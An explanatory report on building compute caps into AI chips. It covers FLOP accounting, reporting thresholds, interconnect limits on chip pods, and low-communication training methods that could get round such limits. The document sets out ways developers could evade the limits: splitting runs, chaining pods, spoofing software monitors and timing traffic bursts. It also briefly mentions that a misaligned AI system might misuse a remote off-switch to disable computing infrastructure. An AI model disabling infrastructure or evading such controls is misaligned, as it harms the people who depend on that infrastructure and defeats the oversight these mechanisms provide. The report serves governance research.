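# Hardware-Enabled Compute Caps and Multiparty Control of AI Training Runs

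## What a compute cap is and the case for building one into chips

A compute cap is a limit on how much computation a single AI training run may use, together with a means of stopping the run at that limit. A cloud company could enforce the cap by cutting off a customer. More ambitious proposals build enforcement into the chips themselves. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes three versions: chips that communicate at full speed only with a small approved group of other chips, chips that stop when a signed licence expires, and chips that start a large job only after several parties have signed for it. As of 2026, these are still mostly proposals.

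### Training runs and how to count them

A current AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the process that sets them. A training program passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, works backwards to find which way each weight should move, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this cycle for weeks or months. A training run is this whole computation, from the start to the finished weights. The term also covers later rounds that train an existing model further.

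Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one elementary piece of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication; FLOP/s is the rate. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts two routes to a total. A developer can work from the model. For a large language model of the standard dense design, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), so a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Or the developer can work from the machines:

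computation in FLOP = number of chips × effective FLOP/s per chip × seconds

The rate has to be the effective one because no chip runs at its peak speed throughout a real job. The Commission puts the peak of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip for AI, at 989 trillion FLOP/s, and multiplies it by the share of that peak the job achieves. An effective rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s is about 40 per cent of the H100's peak. At that rate, 32,000 chips together perform 1.28 × 10^19 FLOP/s and reach 10^26 FLOP after 7.8 million seconds, or about 90 days.

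One such chip working alone would need about 7,900 years, so frontier developers, the few companies building the most capable models, use thousands of chips together. The chips need fast links because each handles a slice of the data or of the model, and they have to combine their results before the next step can begin. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call high-bandwidth communication a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for a frontier developer. At the effective rate above, 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

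Developers pay for machines of this size because a model's score on its training objective improves predictably as computation, data and parameters grow. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws, though Sastry and colleagues note that they are much less reliable for predicting any particular skill. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over the last decade, or tenfold about every 20 months. Costs are growing too, and Sastry and colleagues put the cloud price of 10^26 operations at $100 million or more in early 2024, but the inputs in their footnote ($5.60 per H100-hour at 30 per cent utilisation) give about $520 million.

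### Thresholds, export controls and pauses

The FLOP figures in legislation are easy to mistake for caps. The best-known ones are reporting thresholds.

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for training compute. Under the text as of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a class "with systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The developer must notify the authorities within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computation up front, so the notice may be due before the run begins. The 32,000 chips in the example would pass 10^25 FLOP in nine days, and nothing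 in Article 51 would stop or slow the run.

President Biden's order of October 2023, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), worked in the same way but set a higher threshold. As Sastry and colleagues summarise it, companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast links and could exceed 10^20 operations per second. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024. Executive Order 14148 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

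An export control applies earlier, when the chip is sold. The US rules of October 2022 barred the chips most relevant to AI from sale to Chinese organisations, but a buyer outside the restricted group could run anything on the same chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls this the difference between static and dynamic control. A static control permanently limits the whole chip or withholds it, while a dynamic control lets the chip run at full speed and limits it only when there is a reason to.

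Another proposal would limit how much computing hardware one actor may own. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a 5,000 TFLOP/s ceiling (a TFLOP is a trillion FLOP), which would allow five H100s or sixteen of the older A100s. Such a ceiling limits how fast an actor can compute but not for how long, although five H100s at the effective rate above would still need about 1,600 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

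A voluntary pause is a developer's decision to hold off on a training run. It requires no new hardware, and the developer can start or end it overnight.

A cap differs from all of these because it stops the run itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a secure module, fitted to existing chips, that tracks their computation and halts a run about to exceed its authorised amount. This is awkward to enforce because chips perform individual operations, and people decide which operations count as one run. The same paper acknowledges that if each chip or device enforces its own limit, a developer can in principle split one large run into many small ones that all stay under it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a separate processor beside the AI chip would block any operation that takes the combined run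 over the threshold, including one that merges or builds on intermediate results from earlier work.

The European Commission's counting rules show that deciding what counts as part of a training "run" takes a lot of judgement. A developer who generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. The rules exclude safety evaluations, failed experiments whose results the developer throws away, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. Inside the chip, the arithmetic can look much the same in each case. The Commission also accepts estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure. That margin is reasonable for a notification but less so for a device that halts a job costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

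### The 2024 framework and its caveats

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers including some at OpenAI and most of the others at universities and policy institutes, started from the premise that computing power is easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them and keep them from particular users, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost. A large cluster of chips is also hard to hide because it fills an industrial building and draws tens of megawatts. A handful of companies control the main steps in making advanced chips.

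The paper then lists ways to enforce rules through computing power. The first is to limit networking, so that chips have unrestricted bandwidth within a pre-authorised group and very little outside it. The second, remote enforcement, would have a small processor on the chip hold a signed certificate that a regulator renews from time to time. Without a valid certificate, the chip would stop or slow down. Multiparty control would require cryptographic signatures from several parties to start a large training run. The paper compares this to the permissive action links on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to unlock them. It also lists limits administered by cloud companies, which need no change to the chip.

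They called this kind of enforcement "highly speculative" and its feasibility and robustness "unproven", and they left out many of the security details that an engineer would have to settle. They also warned that every addition to a chip brings new security risks, and that an attacker, or even a misaligned AI system, might use a remote off-switch to disable computing infrastructure. They disagreed among themselves about which of the mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. Three of them, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), added in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that chips with fast links to only a small number of others did not yet exist.

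That assessment has not changed much in two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, describes enforcement embedded in hardware as largely theoretical, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* reports that the enforcement mechanisms are still mostly policy proposals that nobody could build from. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is more optimistic, citing estimates of under a year for limits on links and about a year for licences delivered by firmware update (firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip's basic functions). Those estimates are for versions that don't require redesigning the chip, which explains some of the difference.

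### Why hardware, and why beforehand

Given these caveats, building a cap into the chip needs justification when software and fines are available. Sastry and colleagues give reasons for preferring the chip to each alternative.

The paper's main argument for putting the cap in hardware rather than software is resistance to tampering. Whoever administers a machine can usually change its software. Advanced chips are extremely hard to make, and many of the same features make them hard to alter afterwards, so a restriction built into the silicon should be harder to remove, though the paper presents this as a hope. The restriction also keeps working if the chip is resold or stolen. It prevents a forbidden job from running, whereas a legal rule only discourages it. The paper acknowledges that software is more flexible.

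Penalties are the normal way to regulate, and policymakers often prefer them. The case for building a compute cap into chips rests on harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, such as catastrophes and threats to national security. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, the maximum fine for a developer of a general-purpose model is 3 per cent of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of that size may well discipline a company that files its paperwork late, but it would not cover the damage from a catastrophe. Automatic enforcement also removes some of the doubt about whether a violator will face a penalty, and it could reduce the need for costly physical enforcement.

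This second argument supports prevention in general, which does not have to happen in a chip. A cloud company can already refuse a customer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates that kind of control as deployable today. But a cloud company cannot control chips that somebody else owns. The case for hardware in particular therefore depends on actors who run their own data centres or are in a country whose government will not cooperate. These actors also have the most money and skill to get round the mechanism.

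O'Gara and colleagues add two arguments. The first is that a developer or state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a motive to cheat too, and hardware that lets each side check the other could weaken that motive by providing mutual assurance. The second is that changes to chips take so long to reach commercial production that research has to start before anyone knows whether governments will want the result. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) addresses a more specific use, and lists off-switches, hardware mechanisms and limits on links among the tools a government would need to impose a halt.

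### The case as six premises

The full argument for a hardware cap needs six premises, whose importance varies by design. For example, a limit on links depends most on the second, and a scheme in which several parties sign depends heavily on the fifth.

1. The dangerous capability needs a run above the cap. Whatever the cap is there to prevent, nobody can reach it with less computation than the cap allows.

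2. Such a run needs many closely linked chips. A developer cannot get the same model, at a tolerable cost and in a tolerable time, from chips that exchange data slowly or sit far apart.

3. Chips can detect or block the run. From the operations, the network traffic or the signatures available to it, the hardware can establish that it is part of a run above the cap, and can stop while letting permitted work through.

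4. Bypassing the mechanism costs too much. This has to be true for every actor whom the cap is supposed to restrain, and where those actors include states it has to be true at a state's budget.

5. Those who hold the switch use it as intended. Somebody sets the number, signs the licences and keeps the keys, and that person or body neither abuses the power nor loses it to someone who would.

6. Enough chips carry the mechanism in time. By the date of the first run that the cap is meant to stop, the chips without the mechanism are too few, or too old, to do the job.

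## Limiting the links between chips

The least intrusive way to build a compute cap into hardware is to slow a chip's connections to everything outside a small authorised group, called a pod, without limiting the chip's arithmetic. A developer could then buy 100,000 chips and still be unable to make them work as one machine. Whether this would stop a large training run depends on the size of the pods and the speed of the links between them. The best-known limit, 1 GB/s per chip, is far too high to stop such a run if the pods are large.

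### What chips exchange during training

The simplest way to use many chips is to give each group of them a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. At the end of every step, each copy has its own gradients, which are numbers giving the direction and size of the change each weight needs. The copies have to average their gradients before any of them can continue. Each weight has one gradient, so the volume of this exchange depends on the size of the model and not on the amount of data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) calculates the volume for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the gradients come to 1.34 TB, which each copy has to send and receive at every step. With a step every ten seconds, that requires about 260 GB/s.

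Large models don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers also split the model itself. They can put successive layers on successive chips, which pass activations (the intermediate results one layer produces for the next) forward and gradients back. They can also divide a single layer's matrices among several chips, which then have to combine partial results inside every layer. Or each chip can store only a slice of the weights and fetch the other slices from its neighbours just before it needs them. Dividing matrices puts the heaviest load on the links, and Lockwood writes in online notes on GPU clusters that engineers typically do it within the group of chips with the fastest connections. In a server with eight H100s, each chip has about 900 GB/s of total bandwidth to the other seven.

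Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, needs fast links among the chips running each copy of the model, but the copies don't need to exchange data with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s for the whole group. Training needs more than a hundred thousand times as much, so a limit on links might block large training runs without affecting chatbots.

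### The fixed set

The idea entered US policy through export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule revising the 2022 chip controls, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop controlled chips from training large models with dangerous capabilities. Sastry and colleagues quote the request as covering chips used "in conjunction with large numbers of other such items", a sentence that gives no bandwidth figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the figure of less than 1 GB/s outside a pre-authorised pod to a proposal that grew out of the request, and cites *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For comparison, the reporting rule for large clusters in President Biden's 2023 order applied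 to networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, or 12.5 GB/s.

Also in January 2024, Kulp and colleagues described such a pod in a RAND working paper and called it a "fixed set". Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit that paper with introducing the mechanism.

To define a fixed set, either the manufacturer at the factory or a regulator later decides which chips belong together and signs a list of their identities. The list has to be signed because the owner could otherwise write one that included every chip. When a chip in the pod fails, the owner needs a new signed list before the replacement can join at full speed.

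Each chip must then check that the chip at the other end of a cable is on the list. A serial number can't prove this because anyone can copy it. The H100 already has most of what a better check needs: Nvidia fuses secret keys into it during manufacture, and its start-up code accepts only signed firmware. One chip could send its neighbour a random number, the neighbour could sign it with its secret key, and the first chip could check the signature against the list.

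The link controller lets the link run at full speed if the check succeeds and holds traffic to the low rate if it fails. The controller has to add up the traffic on every path out of the pod, including the ordinary route through the server's main processor and network card, or the owner will use whichever path it doesn't count. In CNAS's design, a security module on the chip would block the chip from running without up-to-date firmware, which could include limits on use. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such a module secure enough.

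The mechanism measures only the volume of traffic between chips, so it works even when that traffic is encrypted. It doesn't require knowing what the chips are computing, counting operations, or working out which operations belong to one run. It therefore avoids most of the accounting problems of a limit set in FLOP.

A limit on links restricts how fast one tightly coupled job can run but not how much compute it can use in total, so it isn't strictly a compute cap. At the effective rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, a pod of 1,024 chips working alone performs 4.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 7.7 years. Few developers would start a run like that, because the result would be obsolete long before it was finished. The mechanism protects only through this delay, so it wouldn't stop a developer who was willing to wait.

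A fixed set also does not restrict work that fits inside a pod, since it is aimed only at the largest models. In its reply to the Commerce Department, CNAS (2024) pointed out that the controls were meant to keep China from a wide range of systems, including surveillance tools and autonomous weapons, and that these need very different amounts of controlled hardware.

### Why pod size matters as much as bandwidth

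Suppose that a developer wants to train a dense model of 400 billion parameters on 32,768 chips. Each chip has 80 GB of memory, works at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and can send 1 GB/s outside its pod. Each step processes 16 million tokens, and each gradient takes two bytes. (The numbers are illustrative arithmetic and come from none of the proposals.) The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives the time that each step spends computing:

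6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^7) = 3.84 × 10^19 FLOP per step

3.84 × 10^19 ÷ (32,768 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.9 seconds

The gradients total 0.8 TB. Chips inside a pod can combine theirs over the fast links, so only the combined gradients have to leave the pod. In the standard averaging method, each pod sends nearly the full volume of the gradients twice, first to add up the pieces and then to share the sums. Each pod therefore sends about 1.6 TB per step, however many chips it has.

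| Chips in pod | Bandwidth out of the pod | Time to send 1.6 TB | Memory in the pod | Time for one pod alone to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 GB/s | 200 s | 0.64 TB | 990 years |
| 72 | 72 GB/s | 22 s | 5.8 TB | 110 years |
| 1,024 | 1,024 GB/s | 1.6 s | 82 TB | 7.7 years |

With pods of 1,024 chips, the 1 GB/s limit has little effect, even though it is far below 900 GB/s. The exchange takes 1.6 seconds and the computing takes 2.9 seconds, so a developer who overlaps the two may lose almost no time. Without any overlap, a run to 10^26 FLOP would take about 135 days instead of 88, a delay of six or seven weeks.

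With pods of eight, the exchange takes almost 70 times as long as the computing. Memory is a further obstacle, because during training the chips hold the weights, the gradients and several running averages for each weight. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, a company developing such limits, gives the conventional figure as about 16 bytes per parameter. This model would therefore need 6.4 TB, ten times what eight chips can hold.

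The developer can still do the run with pods of eight by putting the layers on 16 pods in sequence, with each pod holding a sixteenth of the model. Each pod then has only a sixteenth of the gradients to exchange, which takes 12.5 seconds instead of 200. Activations now have to cross the slow links as well. At 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, they add about half a second, and chips also lose time waiting for the earlier layers to finish. So a step takes at least 13 seconds, and the 88-day run takes more than a year. A government that had decided to break an agreement might well accept that delay, though it would be ruinous for a company racing its competitors.

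The limit slows the pod of 1,024 chips so little because it applies to each chip. Every chip added to a pod adds another 1 GB/s of bandwidth, while the gradients that the pod has to send stay the same size. A limit on the pod as a whole would remove this advantage. At 8 GB/s in total, a pod of 1,024 would also need 200 seconds per step. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore has to fix the size of the pod and specify whether the bandwidth limit is per chip or per pod.

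### How tight the limit could be

Sastry and colleagues left the question of the right bandwidth to further research. Two later efforts suggest limits hundreds of times lower than 1 GB/s per chip.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two older A100 chips each, connected by an ordinary 100-gigabit network. They trained two small language models across both servers and compared the traffic with that of three inference jobs, which the limit is meant to allow. Training used 2 to 3 GB/s on average, while text inference used about 10 KB/s. Image generation used the most of the three inference jobs, with bursts of around 700 KB/s. Video generation used less because each clip takes so long to compute. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 MB/s between servers would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. In the 400-billion-parameter example, which has 2.6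 million training steps, a server of eight chips held to 1 MB/s would need more than 18 days per step to send 1.6 TB, or about 28 hours per step if the model were split over 16 servers.

The two researchers acknowledge that four chips are far fewer than a production cluster has. Their models fitted on one or two chips, whereas companies often spread a single production model over dozens. Their monitor detected the one training method they tested that communicates less, but they don't know how much further such methods can reduce communication. They also didn't test reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores. Most of that work is inference, so its traffic may look much more like that of ordinary inference. The experiment still supports the basic claim that ordinary training and ordinary inference put very different loads on a network.

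Lucid Computing proposes a limit of 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) for a pod of one 72-chip rack, or 1.7 MB/s per chip. The company based this figure on the busiest legitimate use it could model, a rack at full load processing mostly images, which would draw 30 to 60 MB/s. To prevent layers from being spread over several pods, it also proposes a router that would assign each incoming request to a random pod. Pods would have no other way to reach each other, so a pod holding one set of layers could not send its activations to the particular pod holding the next.

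Lucid Computing estimates that a developer who tried to train a 60-trillion-parameter model under these limits would need at least 350 times the usual GPU-hours. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an appendix that the company says was produced by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and because nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it. It also applies to a model about ten times larger than the company's estimate for today's largest, and one rack holds only about a sixtieth of the memory needed to train such a model. The guarantee is weaker for models smaller than the current frontier, according to the brief. Raising the cap to 10 gigabits per second would also divide every estimate by ten.

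### What else the limit would slow

Large-scale inference slows down when a model no longer fits in one pod. Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model has about 6 trillion parameters, which take up 6 TB at one byte each. That fits in a rack with 13.5 TB of memory. If pods were limited to eight H100s, which have 0.64 TB in total, a company would have to divide the model among at least ten pods and send activations over the slow links between them for every token it generates. A regulator who wants to avoid this has to allow pods large enough to hold the largest model in service. But at 16 bytes per parameter, a 13.5 TB rack can also hold the training state of a model with up to about 840 billion parameters, so a company allowed a pod of that size for inference could also use it to train a smaller model, though slowly.

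Even inference that normally stays within the bandwidth limit can exceed it when a server loads the model. At 1 MB/s, the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin saw their own permitted jobs break the limit this way. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or having a trusted server inspect the weights and then send them in at full speed. Loading is easy to tell from training because the data flows in only one direction.

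Tighter limits require the operator to rebuild more of its system. Lucid Computing would turn each pod into what it calls a pure inference appliance. When a model needs to search the web or run code, the pod would send a structured request to a program elsewhere, and the result would come back as a new query through the random router. That query would probably reach a different pod, so the user's whole conversation would have to be sent again. Lucid Computing thinks companies could manage this with modest changes for plain text generation, but expects much more disruption for interactive debugging, fine-tuning and research code. These are a large part of AI developers' work, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that experiments, as opposed to final training runs, account for a significant share of chip use.

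Scientific computing is the harder case, because it can need the same kind of network as training. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks handled by different processors, and neighbouring blocks have to exchange their edge values at every time step. Slow links would therefore delay a forecast just as they delay a training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test any scientific computing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of which bandwidth would stop frontier training and still permit legitimate supercomputing. Such a bandwidth may not exist. The rule could allow a national laboratory a much larger pod, but the laboratory would then own a machine that can train large models, and the rule would depend on trust or inspection after all.

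Sastry and colleagues argue that chip-level limits should not affect consumer uses, and note that gamers gain nothing from linking large numbers of GPUs.

Brookwood, an analyst quoted in Dark Reading's *What Using Security to Regulate AI Chips Could Look Like*, doubted that chipmakers would accept security mechanisms that slow down chips and networks, since they all compete to sell the fastest hardware. A fixed set keeps full speed inside the pod, which should make it easier for them to accept than a slower chip. But they would still have reason to object, because their largest customers buy chips to connect tens of thousands of them.

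### Racks that outgrow the rule

The natural boundary of a pod is where the fastest links end. Cables at those speeds have to be short and high-quality, so the hardware already has a boundary there. But the number of chips inside that boundary keeps changing. Lockwood gives a pod size of eight for a server of H100s and 72 for a rack of Nvidia's GB200, the following generation. Each chip in the GB200 rack also has twice the H100's bandwidth, about 1.8 TB/s. An earlier Nvidia system, the DGX GH200, can connect up to 256 chips at the H100's full speed.

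Suppose a regulator had capped fast-linked groups at eight chips in 2024. Nvidia's next main product connected 72 chips through one set of fast links, so the regulator would have had to either cripple every new rack or raise the cap to 72. In the 400-billion-parameter example, raising the cap to 72 cuts the gradient exchange from 200 seconds to 22, because the bandwidth limit applies per chip. Raising it again to 256 would cut the exchange to about 6 seconds, only twice the time spent on computing.

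Chips also get faster. Lucid Computing's appendix lists an effective speed of 2.88 × 10^17 FLOP/s for one GB200 rack, which would let the rack reach 10^26 FLOP alone in 11 years. That speed is probably about twice too high, because it seems to be based on the peak Nvidia quotes for sparse arithmetic. Even at half that speed, the rack would need 22 years, compared with 110 for 72 of the chips in the example. Part of the gain comes from computing with less precise numbers. A fixed limit on the number of chips in a pod therefore permits more computation with each generation.

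The alternative is to define the pod by its total computing rate and memory, and to set the outside limit for the whole pod. A regulator could then keep the rule unchanged when a manufacturer puts more chips in a rack, but would have to tell customers that a new rack may count as several pods. Either way, the rule would need to define "pod" carefully. Lockwood uses the word for a group of chips that share memory over the fastest links, but notes that some builders, including Meta, use it for any part of a larger cluster whose chips can all communicate without congestion, which can be much bigger than a rack.

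### On the chip or around it

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits in the chip itself as "speculative", the lowest of its four grades, for concepts with no clear way to implement them. Although external limits on the size of a cluster would slow the same traffic, it rates them two grades higher, as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research.

A limit in the chip needs new or modified hardware, a way to sign and update the lists of members, and protection against physical tampering by the chip's owner. Somebody must also choose the bandwidth and pod size years before the chips are in use, and the survey found no analysis to guide that choice. Training methods that need less communication keep improving, so a limit that looks safe at the design stage may be too loose by the time the chips ship.

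An external limit uses switches, network cards and cables that companies already sell. If the limit turns out to be set wrong, an engineer can change it in an afternoon. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple software monitors and limiters would take a couple of person-weeks of work. They also report that Amodo, another group working on the problem, has built a limiter for a single tray of a rack using network cards with their own processors.

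However, those person-weeks of work provide very little security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype software runs on the inspected company's machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable". Their monitor also takes readings only every 15 seconds, so a developer could time short bursts to fall between them, at least until a separate alarm for total volume went off. A serious external limit has to sit in a sealed device on the only cable out of the pod, and inspectors have to check that there are no others. Lucid Computing's list of safeguards includes cameras, custom enclosures, spot checks, an initial look inside every machine for undeclared network parts, and measures against wireless links.

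All this is feasible in a declared data centre whose owner has agreed to admit inspectors, for example under a treaty. It would not restrict chips smuggled to an undeclared data centre, because the limiter stays on the original cable. The Commerce Department was asking about exported chips, and for those the restriction would have to be built into the chip.

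## Training a model over slow links

A limit on links stops a large training run only if the run needs its chips to exchange data constantly. *Agora* (2026), a report on training over the internet, lists three assumptions behind ordinary large-scale training: fast links, identical chips, and a stable pool of hardware under one owner. Since 2023, researchers have trained models with hundreds of times less traffic between groups of chips and little loss of quality at small scale. Their methods would remove most of the delay caused by a limit of 1 GB/s per chip. But each group normally has to hold a whole copy of the model, which is hard in a small pod, and the methods have been tested publicly only at scales far below the frontier.

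### Many local steps, then one average

In low-communication training, the copies of a model no longer average their gradients at every step. Each group of chips starts from the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for many steps, say 100, without contacting the other groups. Each group then works out how far its weights have moved, and the groups average these changes:

change in one group = starting weights − that group's weights after its local steps

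average change = sum of the changes ÷ number of groups

The groups treat the average as a gradient and use it to update the starting weights. The update usually includes momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. Every group then begins the next round from the same new weights.

Because each group trains on different data, their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Averaging those copies gives a different model from the one that ordinary training, which synchronises at every step, would produce. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, showed that the difference can be small. On a standard collection of web text, eight groups performed as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

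In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model on 32,768 chips, pods of eight computed for 2.9 seconds per step and then needed 200 seconds to exchange gradients. Exchanging once every 100 steps reduces the average exchange time to 2 seconds per step. The 88-day run then takes about 150 days if the chips are idle during each exchange, compared with almost 17 years if they exchange at every step. The delay nearly disappears if the chips keep computing during the exchange.

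However, this calculation leaves out memory. A pod of eight has only a tenth of the memory needed to train the model, however rarely it exchanges data. If the developer again spreads each copy over 16 pods, a step takes around 3.6 seconds, including the time to send activations. The run then takes about 107 days, plus the time that pods spend waiting for earlier layers. With the same arrangement, the run took more than a year when the copies exchanged gradients at every step. So low-communication training removes most of the delay even here, provided that it still works with 256 groups.

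Researchers are also working on the memory problem directly. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained over the internet on 16 separate 48 GB chips. This kind of model has many specialised parts and uses only a few for each token, so no chip had to train all of it. The model performed about as well as centrally trained ones. A model this size would fit on a single large chip anyway, so the result is weak evidence about models that need several terabytes of memory.

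### DeepMind's later versions

The 2023 method reduced total traffic but still sent it in large bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips keep training. It also sends each number in four bits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the combined reduction in bandwidth is 100-fold.

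*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) then removed the need for the groups to keep pace with each other. A central program collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. With eight groups, the method matched ordinary training for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In a longer test on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks and 58.8 per cent on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 per cent for ordinary training.

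*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84 (105 MB/s), about a tenth of what the proposed limit would allow a single chip.

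These are the best-controlled results available, because the team compared each method on the same models and data, but the runs were small. The 5-billion-parameter run used about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 3,300 times less than 10^26.

The team's main aim was to cope with broken hardware. In ordinary training, one failed chip can stall the whole cluster. In the team's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for eight loosely connected groups. Electricity is another motive. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is difficult to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. Developers will therefore keep improving these methods whether or not anyone limits their links.

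### Runs over the internet

Smaller companies have trained larger models on scattered servers linked by ordinary internet connections. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 8.3 minutes to exchange results, so they were computing 82 per cent of the time.

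*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run in the published record. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model of 72 billion parameters. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes to the model's parameters, rounded to two bits, and saved the remainder to add to the next round. This made the updates more than 146 times smaller. To fit the model on eight chips, participants moved parts of the training state to the server's ordinary memory whenever the chips didn't need them.

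Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, over connections of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The upload speed comes to 1.7 MB/s per chip, which is also what Lucid Computing's strict proposal would allow. The real connections were probably faster, because the paper's compression figures put each update at about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 megabits per second. Even if they were several times faster, they were still far slower than 1 GB/s per chip.

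The paper tested its model and several others with the same software. The table calculates computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
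| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did slightly worse than the two centrally trained models on some other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The comparison isn't controlled, since the developers used different data and training recipes, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Still, the results show that a run over slow links can produce a usable model of this size. Finishing a large run over the internet is little evidence that the model is usable, since Consilience scored no better than guessing.

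### The cost of adding groups

A developer limited to small pods needs many groups, and the evidence is thinnest for training with large numbers of groups. Epoch AI analyzed the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a study of how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Epoch AI concluded that going from one group to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training computation, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in groups multiplied the computation needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as ordinary training, and the 256 groups in the example would need about three times as much.

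This is a long extrapolation from a handful of groups. It may be too pessimistic at eight groups, where DeepMind found almost no loss in 2026, but the same results show why using more groups is harder. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the changes from different groups point in nearly unrelated directions, so they partly cancel when averaged. With 16 groups, the average is only about a quarter as long as a typical change. The team corrected for this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 groups, the correction raised the image score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 reached with eight groups. Text scores barely differed. The researchers expect larger models and longer training to reduce the loss.

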